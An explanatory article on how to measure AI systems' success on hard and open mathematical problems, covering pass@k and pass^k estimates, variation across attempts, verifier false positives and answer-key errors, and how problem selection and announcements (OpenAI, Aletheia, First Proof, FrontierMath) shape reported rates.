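Deciding the number of attempts in advance removes the bias. So does continuing until the second success and estimating the success rate as 1/(n − 1), where n is the total number of attempts. OpenAI measured its success rate after it already had a proof, so its figure is free of this bias as long as it counted only new attempts.

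### One solution or success every time

With a pass rate of 50% and independent attempts, at least one of five attempts succeeds 97% of the time, but all five succeed only 3% of the time. Evaluators call the first probability pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate both probabilities from n attempts with c successes. They take every possible group of k attempts from the n and count the groups with at least one success, or with nothing but successes:

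$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Suppose 4 of 10 attempts succeed and k is 3. The 10 attempts can form 120 different groups of three. All three attempts fail in 20 of these groups, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100/120, or 83%. All three succeed in 4 groups, so the estimate of pass^3 is 4/120, or 3.3%.

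The estimate of pass^k from groups is right on average. Putting the observed 40% into the first pair of formulas instead gives 78% and 6.4%, and this method overstates pass^k on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that, for pass^k, this amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so one lucky success can count several times in the same group.

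Pass@k suits an open problem when a wrong proof is easy to reject. A mathematician who needs one correct proof loses only time and money on the failures. Pass^k matters to someone who will use the system repeatedly without checking each result.

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 50 simulated banking tasks. The results below are for the 25 tasks in which the agent also had to deal with a simulated colleague.

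| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks solved at least once in eight | Tasks solved all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |

Grok solved more tasks at least once than any other model, but it solved no task on every attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol solved the fewest tasks at least once but was the most dependable across attempts. With only 25 tasks, differences of one or two tasks mean little, and Rupawalla considers the differences in average pass rate inconclusive.

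### Why an average rate hides the variation

A model with an average pass rate of 50% over a list of problems might solve each one in half of its attempts, or might always solve half of them and never solve the rest. Stump and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at each of 100 questions, enough to tell these cases apart. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly in a given number of attempts.

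| Correct attempts out of 20 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 60 | 56 |
| 1–4 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| 5–9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10–14 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 15–19 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| All 20 | 27 | 5 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 solved 27 questions in all 20 attempts and another 25 in none. Only 16 questions fell in the middle, with 5 to 14 successes. If the model had a 52% chance on every question, it would solve a given question 20 times out of 20 only about twice in a million. So a problem that a model solves about half the time, like the unit distance problem, may be less typical than an average near 50% suggests.

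Pass@k for a list must therefore be calculated for each problem and then averaged. Applying the formula directly to GPT-5.5's 52% success rate predicts that it would solve practically every question at least once in 20 attempts, but it solved only 75. Opus 4.7 had fewer correct attempts than Gemini (15% against 20%) but solved more questions at least once (44 against 40), because it got many questions right only occasionally.

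Those occasional successes can include problems that a stronger model misses. In September 2026, Stump and colleagues gave newer models one attempt at each question, and four questions went unsolved. Weaker models had solved two of those four in May, when they had 20 attempts each.

Results from one attempt per problem can't show how much repeated attempts vary. Suppose half of those attempts succeed. If the model solves every problem half the time, a second attempt at each will raise the share solved at least once to 75%. If it always solves the same half, the share will stay at 50%. Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. Apart from exceptional cases, n attempts per problem determine pass@k for a list only up to k = n, however long the list is. Any figure for a larger k depends on an assumption about how pass rates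 vary between problems.

More attempts at the same problems are also no substitute for more problems. Let N be the number of attempts at each of M problems drawn at random from some wider class. The variance of the average pass rate, as an estimate for that class, is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{q}{MN},$$

where τ² is the variance of the true pass rates between problems and q is the average of p(1 − p). Extra attempts reduce only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu calculated a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, which is far too optimistic.

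### How large the variation is in practice

On a long list of tasks, lucky and unlucky attempts largely cancel out. Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the lowest and highest scores in ten runs of the same 500 tasks. A gap that size could be mistaken for a small improvement, but it is much smaller than the variation on individual tasks. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run on one scaffold. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times.

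*AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding scenarios. The overall score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but the model passed 16 of the scenarios in some runs and failed them in others. It passed 15 every time and failed one every time.

Results varied less for formal proofs in *VERITAS* (2026), where researchers ran the full theorem-proving system three times with each of two models. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the system proved 34 of 69 theorems in all three runs, 27 in none, and eight in some runs but not others. With GPT-6 Luna, results differed between runs for 11 of 95 theorems.

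Better models can also be more consistent across attempts. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times each on finding the causes of software failures. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but the share solved in some runs and not others was 7–8%, compared with 32–36% for Luna. Most of Sol's advantage in a single run came from more consistently solving cases that Luna solved only sometimes.

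Short tests are much noisier. In April 2025, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points for nine models over 20 runs of mathematics tests, including one with 30 questions and one with 40. Independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points, so the highest figures must either measure a broader spread or reflect something that raised or lowered the scores of whole runs.

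*ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran reasoning methods and models 30 times each. Their scores overlapped so much that comparing a single run of each could reverse a ranking.

### Epoch AI's repeated runs on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) is an early attempt to find the limit of repeated sampling on very hard mathematics. Across 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 problems, a single run solved 29% of the problems on average, and 46% were solved at least once. Going from one run to two raised the share solved at least once by 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 to 32 raised it by only 1.5.

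Epoch AI then pooled these results with 95 runs of other models and settings. Together, the 127 runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that nothing else in the pool solved, while 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems. ChatGPT Agent was the only system in the pool with web search, which may have helped more than further repetition would have.

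To test whether more repetition would help, Epoch AI picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times. Every attempt failed. These new attempts put the pass rate on each problem below 3% with 95% confidence. The earlier failures shouldn't count toward this bound, because they were the reason for choosing these problems. The pass rate may still be above zero. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, its pass rate is 1 in 1,024. At that rate, 100 attempts will all fail about 91% of the time, and it would take about 710 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

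An AI system can get the same score in two runs while solving different problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs on Tier 4, the most difficult part of FrontierMath. Together the runs solved eight different problems, so only four were solved in both. The runs weren't exact repeats, since one used the ChatGPT web app and the other used Epoch AI's own scaffold.

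All these counts are for the original question set, which Epoch AI replaced in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Some of the problems that seemed too hard for AI systems in 2025 may have had incorrect reference answers.

### When attempts are not independent

The intervals and bounds for a single problem assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that none affects another. Attempts that build on earlier ones most obviously violate this assumption. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a model made up to three passes at randomly sampled mathematical conjectures. In one third-pass response, the model ruled out an approach that both earlier attempts had proposed. Three such passes are more like one long attempt than three short ones, so a success on the third does not mean a pass rate of one in three.

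Attempts can also fail for the same reason. All 16 attempts by the theorem-proving system in *h1* (2026) at one Erdős problem ended because Lean ran out of time. If the failures were independent, they would put the pass rate below 17%, and that bound is valid for the system as its developers set it up. But it is weak evidence about the model's mathematical ability, because the same time limit stopped every attempt and a different limit might change all 16 results at once.

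Conditions can also shift between batches of attempts. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports two sets of repeated runs with the same model and configuration. In the first, results varied on 25% of 87 tasks. The second used 50 of those tasks, and results varied on 46% of them. That is about 23 tasks, compared with the roughly 13 expected from a random selection. The 50 tasks may have been an unusual selection, or something about the model or its environment may have changed between the two sets.

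Even a weak link between attempts is costly. If the outcomes of any two attempts have a correlation of r, then n attempts carry only as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With r = 0.05, 100 attempts are worth about 17. An interval around 50% then runs from roughly 26% to 74% instead of 40% to 60%. Adding attempts under the same conditions doesn't solve the problem, because their combined value can never exceed that of 1/r = 20 independent attempts.

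Evaluators can check whether the conditions of a batch affect its results by spreading attempts over different days and servers. With a true pass rate of 50%, a batch of ten independent attempts should usually have three to seven successes. If some batches have one success and others nine, the conditions matter, and the evaluator needs more batches rather than more attempts in each.

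## Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

A pass rate counts the attempts that a verifier accepts, and these may not be the ones that succeed. On open problems, evaluators rely on proof checkers, test programs, expert readers and other AI models, and each lets through different mistakes.

### Proofs in Lean

Lean checks every step of a proof, so it rejects one with a gap. A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one mathematicians were asking about. For one result on unit distances, the package *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* (listed on Reservoir, an online index of Lean packages) reduces this check to reading a single file, which defines the number of unit-distance pairs and states the theorem. Software then confirms that the full proof establishes that statement.

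A formal statement of a problem can look correct but fail to capture the intended question. Vaught's conjecture, a question in logic, concerns how many different countable structures can satisfy a set of axioms. One form of it rules out any number between the number of integers and the number of real numbers. Under the continuum hypothesis, no such number exists, so this form follows without any information about the structures. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, omits the conjecture for this reason.

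Results are usually announced before anyone has had time to check the formal statements. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and his coauthors consider normal for research mathematics.

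Formalizing is also extra work, because Lean's libraries cover only a small part of research mathematics. That is largely why the 18-page unit distance proof needed 1.2 million lines. AI now does much of this work. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) announced a Lean version eight days after OpenAI published the result. Adamczewski and Bloom also use Lean to check proofs of Erdős problems. If a test requires the system to write the Lean proof itself, a correct argument that the system can't formalize counts as a failure.

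### Programs that test a construction

Some open problems can be solved by finding a single object with certain properties, such as a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. After mathematicians built one with 428 rows in 2005, the smallest open case had 668 rows, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). A program can test a candidate of that size by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes an ordinary computer about a second. It doesn't matter how anyone found the candidate or whether they can explain it.

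*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) builds a benchmark from problems whose candidate solutions a program can check without formal proofs. This makes large numbers of attempts easy to grade, but most open problems don't have this form. The unit distance conjecture, for example, is about what happens as the number of points grows without limit, so no single arrangement of points can disprove it. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results in October.

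The program also checks only what its author thought to check. One that uses rounded decimals might accept two points 1.0000001 units apart as exactly one unit apart. Software tests have a similar weakness, because they run the code on a limited set of inputs and can miss errors that occur on others.

### Expert readers and First Proof

Experts can judge whether a proof answers the intended question, whether a gap is easy to fix and whether the argument is new, but they are slow and sometimes change their minds. The clearest record of how they grade AI proofs comes from First Proof, a project run by mathematicians. Contributors take the problems from their own research, and have solved them but not published the solutions. The problems are therefore not strictly open, but a model can't look up the contributor's proof, and graders have a human solution to compare with.

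Eleven mathematicians posted the first ten problems in *First Proof* (2026) on February 5, 2026, and revealed the answers nine days later. The paper set no formal grading scheme. Anyone could enter, and informal online discussion settled which proofs were right. The organizers also tried the problems on AI systems, according to Howlett's *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (2026). The systems produced a confident proof for every problem, but only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those already existed.

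OpenAI revised its own score within a week. On February 14, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the company's ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians pointed out possible holes in at least one of them the same day. By February 20, the company had concluded that its proof for problem 2 was wrong and that at least five proofs were likely correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports about five correct proofs for OpenAI after expert review, and six for Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, as judged by a majority of assessors.

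Even if the verdicts are right, five out of ten is not a pass rate over independent attempts, because OpenAI used successive versions of a model still in training and its staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy. For some problems, they also chose the best of a few attempts.

In June, First Proof ran the systems itself, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. Four systems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three scaffolds from universities, each got one try at each of ten new problems, with 24 hours and no human help. They produced 39 solutions because one system lost an answer to a technical fault. Thirty specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system wrote them, and two or three specialists read each solution.

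The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. A solution with a mathematical error could still be rated as needing only minor revisions if the referee judged that a mathematician in the field could be trusted to fix the error without anyone reviewing the fix.

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. The best system was ProofCouncil, a scaffold built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. In *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) gave ProofCouncil's score as six or seven and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's as four or five, because some answers were close to the line between minor and major revisions. First Proof's later comparisons imply scores of seven for ProofCouncil and five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

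A pass did not always mean a complete or original solution. Problem 3 asked for which probabilities a certain inequality holds. ProofCouncil settled only some values, and all three referees passed it. The contributors hadn't settled every value either. On problem 2, three systems passed with proofs that closely followed a published paper by the contributor, Richard Schwartz, and two of them didn't cite it. First Proof had told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however poor the citations.

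Grading took far more effort than running the cheapest system. ChatGPT's ten answers cost $117 in total, while thirty referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. The solutions also tended to explain routine steps in great detail and skip over the hardest ones, so a referee could read a long way before finding the gap.

First Proof began to penalize wrong answers in its third round, in October. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as correct, and a blank answer got zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results for all five systems.

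| System | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (mainly GPT-6 Astra) | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 |
| MerLean (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) | 4 |
| Siege (Claude Opus 5.5) | 3 |
| Humanize (Kimi K3) | 0 |

Siege declined to answer five problems, so it solved 30% of the problems but got 60% of its submitted answers right. A user who has to read every answer may care more about the 60% figure. According to First Proof (2026), the run with Astra alone cost $36 and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. The problems and the scoring both changed between June and October, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate.

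### Models as judges

An AI model can grade thousands of proofs that no team of experts would have time to read. Its main weakness is that it tends to accept plausible mistakes, and other models tend to accept the same ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were marked correct by at least six of eight model judges.

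Taking a majority vote among judges, instead of using a single judge, can lower the share of accepted proofs that are correct. Suppose one third of wrong proofs are deceptive and fool a judge 80% of the time, while the rest never do. A single judge then accepts about 27% of wrong proofs. A majority vote of very many judges accepts all the deceptive ones, or 33% of wrong proofs, which is a quarter more. If a single judge accepts 95% of correct proofs, the vote can raise that figure only to 100%, which is a smaller proportional increase. Iyengar found this effect with real judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

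A judge can also approve a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) adds a separate first step where the model checks whether the proof addresses the assigned problem. It tests judges on 16 solutions from First Proof's June round. Referees had found 13 of them flawed and three correct. Because only three were correct, the test gives little evidence of how often a judge rejects correct proofs.

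### Why more attempts can mean more wrong answers

Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and a verifier accepts all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts the 100 correct answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 100 of the 595 accepted answers, or about 17%, are correct.

In general, let p be the true pass rate, τ the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured pass rate is

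$$s = \tau p + f(1-p),$$

and the share of accepted answers that are right is τp/s. In the example, the measured pass rate is about 6%, six times the true rate. With a true rate of 50%, the same verifier would give 52.5%, and 95% of the accepted answers would be right. On a chart of pass rate against compute, a lenient grader therefore hardly affects a point near one half but can multiply the rates at small budgets.

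If 1% of attempts are correct, the verifier must accept fewer than about one in 900 wrong answers for 90% of the answers it accepts to be right. This is a good reason to require proofs in Lean when successes are rare.

Extra attempts don't solve the problem. Iyengar considers a system that makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random, or nothing if the verifier accepts none. The chance that it submits a correct answer is

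$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The table applies this to the example.

| Attempts | At least one is correct | System submits a correct answer | System submits a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% | 83% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 17% | 83% |

With 1,000 attempts, the system has almost certainly found a correct answer, but the verifier has also accepted about 50 wrong ones, and its output doesn't show which is correct. If the model can't solve the problem (p = 0), every acceptance is an error, yet the chance of at least one acceptance in 100 attempts is still 99.4%. An evaluator who used this verifier to calculate pass@100 would conclude that the model can solve nearly any problem.

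Researchers hoped to improve weak models by sampling until an answer passed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) objected that for coding and reasoning, they often had only software tests or model judges, which accept some wrong answers. In later work, Iyengar showed that with enough samples, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%. Iyengar also found that software tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when a more capable model writes them, so a false-positive rate measured on an old model may be too low for a new one.

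### Aletheia's sweep of the Erdős problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open in Thomas Bloom's catalog, and had to deal with many false positives. Aletheia writes a proof, checks it with a verifier that works in ordinary language, and revises it. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) gives the count after each stage.

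| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Responses that Aletheia's verifier passed | 212 |
| Responses that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new, in full or in part | 5 |

Mathematicians, most of them not specialists, made a quick first selection that left 27 candidates for experts to study more closely. In the final count, 137 of the 200 gradable responses were fundamentally flawed. Even if every response the verifier rejected was also flawed, the verifier still passed about 22% of all flawed responses. People graded only the responses it passed, so nobody knows how many correct solutions it rejected.

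Another 50 responses were valid proofs of something other than the intended problem, often something trivial. Sometimes Aletheia chose the wrong meaning of an ambiguous term because it hadn't received the definitions on Bloom's website. In other cases the website or Erdős himself had left out a condition. Erdős had misstated problem 75 in one of his papers, and the website copied his statement accurately. Aletheia's solution was correct and not trivial, but it didn't answer the question Erdős had meant to ask, and a Lean proof of the same statement wouldn't have either.

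The sweep's pass rate is 9%, 1.9% or 0.7%, depending on what counts as success. The lowest figure is for the five results that appear to be new, of which two are full solutions and three are partial. The team had counted nine new results before it finished searching the literature, which took longer than checking the proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, from November 2026, counts only four.

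### Correct, but not what was claimed

The other eight of Aletheia's 13 correct answers were already in the literature. The system found the published solutions to five of these problems. It seems to have worked out its own solutions to the other three, and people later found earlier ones. One of those three, number 397, is a variant of a question from a 2012 contest to select China's olympiad team.

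OpenAI had overlooked the same issue two months before the sweep. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and said that "open" in his catalog meant only that he personally knew of no paper that solved the problem. GPT-5 had found papers that did. Weil deleted the post, and in November *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) described the ten results as "previously published solutions".

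Finding ten forgotten papers is useful, but it tests literature search rather than the ability to prove something new. A proof checker would accept a correct copy of an old proof, so someone has to search the literature before counting a success on an open problem. Feng and colleagues caution that even a careful search can miss an earlier solution.

A solution can also be new but answer an easier version of the problem. Erdős's exact claim in 1946 was that, for some constant C, the number of unit-distance pairs among n points never exceeds $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ once n is large. Disproving this means showing that, for every C, arbitrarily large sets of points exceed the limit. Levent Alpöge proved this in one page, and Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* contains a Lean version. OpenAI's result is stronger because its exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed positive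 δ.

The two results are far apart. A count of

$$n^{1+1/\sqrt{\log\log n}}$$

would eventually exceed Erdős's limit for every C, but its exponent still shrinks toward 1. It would therefore disprove the 1946 statement without disproving the looser conjecture that the maximum is $n^{1+o(1)}$. A fixed δ disproves both. The formal problem that Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, submitted to a collection of Lean challenges requires the fixed δ. If an evaluator accepted any disproof of the 1946 wording, Alpöge's one-page argument would also count, and a pass rate under that rule could be much higher.

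OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems in its October release and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Anyone who calculates a success rate from such a release has to decide whether to count these partial results.

### When the answer key is wrong

On problems with known answers, the verifier can compare each answer with a stored one, but then every mistake in the key becomes a grading error. FrontierMath had many more of these mistakes than its makers first thought. According to Epoch AI, human reviewers who rechecked a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update addressed errors in 42%.

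Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Models scored higher on the new version, while their ranking stayed much the same. This suggests that correct answers were often marked wrong under the old answer key. If the old key was wrong for all 147 of these problems, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the original version.

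The change was especially large on Tier 4, the hardest part. GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old version and 72.5% on the new one, though the two scores come from different sources and may reflect different test conditions. As long as evaluators trusted the answer key, repeated attempts could not have exposed the faulty questions, because a model that answered one correctly every time would have had a measured pass rate of zero on it.

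## Which problems are tried and which results are announced

Even a perfect verifier can check only the attempts it receives. People choose which problems the model works on and, later, which results to publish. These choices can make a model that fails on 99% of open problems appear to solve a good share of them, even if no one makes a false statement.

### Three filters

Suppose a developer tries a model on 500 open problems. The model's pass rate is 0.1% on 480 of them, 10% on 15 and 60% on the other five. Its average pass rate is 1%, and one attempt at each problem yields about five solutions.

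The choice of problems is one filter. If the developer skips the 480 hardest, perhaps on a specialist's advice, it can still expect 4.5 solutions, but the average pass rate rises to 22.5%. Skipping them is sensible because attempts cost money, but a reader who doesn't know they were skipped will think the model is far better at open problems than it is.

How long a problem has been open is a poor guide to its difficulty. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes someone who works in mathematics and finds AI results in other fields astonishing, but jokes that in their own field the AI has only beaten Dan, the one person who seriously tried the problem in the past decade.

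Developers also choose which problems get more attempts. While working on Navier–Stokes, OpenAI moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, so those problems got less effort than the one it solved. Developers can also repeat attempts only on problems that the model has already solved, as OpenAI did for its unit distance chart.

The last filter is the choice of what to announce, and it applies even when no company is involved. Many people now try AI models on open problems, and those who fail have little reason to say so. Henry Yuen, who proved a weak form of a theorem about repeated quantum games in 2016, tried GPT-5.5 on the stronger form in the summer of 2026 and got little out of it. A month later, OpenAI announced that a newer model had proved the theorem, and thezvi reports that Yuen then mentioned his own attempt. Without the announcement, that attempt would probably have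 stayed private.

### Why solved problems have high pass rates

Suppose the developer makes one attempt at each of N problems and then one fresh attempt at each problem that the model solved. The model solves problem i in the first round with probability $p_i$. It solves the problem in both rounds with probability $p_i^2$. The expected number of problems solved once is the sum of the $p_i$, and the expected number solved twice is the sum of the $p_i^2$. Given that the first attempt at a problem succeeded, the chance that a fresh one also succeeds is therefore

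$$\frac{p_1^2 + \dots + p_N^2}{p_1 + \dots + p_N} = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]},$$

where E means the average over all the problems tried. The average pass rate for the whole list is only $E[p]$. For the 500 problems, the calculation runs as follows.

| Problems | Pass rate on each | Expected number solved in the first round | Expected number solved again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 0.1% | 0.48 | 0.0005 |
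| 15 | 10% | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 60% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| All 500 | 1.0% on average | 4.98 | 1.95 |

Fresh attempts at the solved problems succeed 39% of the time (1.95/4.98), which is 39 times the average for the list. The five easiest problems make up 1% of the list but account for 60% of the expected solutions, so they dominate any later test on solved problems.

The gap depends on how much the problems differ. Since $E[p^2]$ equals $E[p]^2$ plus the variance of p,

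$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = E[p] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{E[p]}.$$

If every problem had the same pass rate, the variance would be zero and solved problems would be no easier than the rest. But pass rates on research problems vary widely. GPT-5.5 solved about a quarter of the Leipzig questions in all 20 attempts and another quarter in none.

Making more attempts in the first round lowers the success rate on solved problems. With ten attempts at each problem, the same model solves about 20 of the 500 at least once. Fresh attempts at those 20 succeed only 20% of the time, because the extra attempts add problems that the model rarely solves. The rate on solved problems therefore depends on the number of first-round attempts, as well as on the model and the list.

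This selection does not bias the repeat measurement for the solved problem itself. If the true pass rate on a problem is 60%, fresh attempts at it will succeed 60% of the time on average, whatever led the developer to choose it. The same holds for the rate of about half on the unit distance problem, provided that OpenAI left out the original success. Including it can inflate the rate a lot in a small sample. If the true rate is 10%, one original success and nine fresh attempts give an average reported rate of 19%.

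A bias returns if the developer measures several problems and then picks the best result. If five solved problems each have a true pass rate of 50% and the developer makes ten fresh attempts at each, the highest of the five measured rates will average 68%. Measuring the chosen problem again with a new set of attempts would remove the bias.

### Ten results in August 2026

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on August 1, presented results from an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. One result is a tighter limit on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space. Another proves that a non-sofic group exists, an algebraic structure that finite ones can't approximate in a particular way. All ten came with proofs in Lean. OpenAI described each as resolving a long-standing open problem or making substantial progress on one,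 so not all ten are complete solutions.

OpenAI put the cost at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to mean less than $2,000 for each problem, while Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* took it as the total. The announcement supports the second reading, which works out to about $200 per result, since it gives the price of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems".

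The $2,000 figure is also lower than the project's full cost. It is based on the prices of Sol, an OpenAI model already on sale, because Astra wasn't on sale. It covers finding the solutions but not preparing manuscripts or writing Lean proofs, which came later. As worded, it also leaves out every problem on which Astra failed.

In a post that thezvi quotes, Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote, "we did try other major problems without success". He added that Astra had solved no Millennium Prize problems and that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem. Neither he nor the announcement gave the number of unsolved problems OpenAI had tried. Willison pointed out on the day of the release that nobody outside the company knew how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving them.

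The only figure for how many problems OpenAI tried is a rumor. In a Mastodon post, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a blog's report of talk in San Francisco that OpenAI tried "something like 500 problems", and calculates a success rate of about 2%. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the number, and the 2% would be uncertain even if it had. The company called the ten results "a selection", so there may have been more successes. The number of attempts per problem is also unknown.

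Even if the figure of 500 is right and Astra attempted each problem once, the ten successes don't show how reliably it can solve those ten problems. New attempts at them would succeed every time if Astra always solves the same ten, but only 2% of the time if it is equally likely to solve any of the 500. OpenAI could check this cheaply by retrying the ten, at about $200 per attempt.

The cost per result also depends on the missing number of problems tried. If OpenAI spent an average of $200 on each of 500 problems, the ten results cost $10,000 each, 50 times the $200 that readers got from the announcement. That is still cheap for an answer to a well-known open problem, but the real figure could be higher, because a failed attempt may use its whole budget while a successful one can stop early.

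OpenAI's description of the problems made the results seem more surprising than they were. It first said that there had been no progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. According to Scientific American, specialists objected that the key step in the non-sofic group proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof relied on an argument from a 2016 paper of his without crediting it. OpenAI then changed the wording. Relying on earlier work does not make the proofs less correct, but if Astra succeeded on problems where recent papers had supplied most of the ideas needed, its pass rate may be much lower on problems without such papers.

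The ten problems are also a misleading test for other models, because the list consists of problems Astra had solved. Levent Alpöge soon solved five of them with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but that doesn't mean Fable solves half of all major open problems.

### Four thousand problems in October 2026

OpenAI disclosed much more with its next batch, 722 manuscripts released on October 6 from the internal model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised statistics on the number of problems attempted. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that number as about 4,000, citing the accompanying repository.

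With 4,000 as the denominator of the pass rate, the right numerator is still not obvious. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can contain a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI claimed a full solution for 63% of the families, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

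| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A manuscript | 722 | 18% |
| A family of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A family with a claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A family with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The 18% is too high as a pass rate, because several manuscripts can answer the same question. The 3.9% is probably too low, since a proof can be correct before anyone formalizes it. That leaves roughly 6% to 9%, depending on whether partial results count. Even that range assumes that each family corresponds to one of the 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published all the model's successes.

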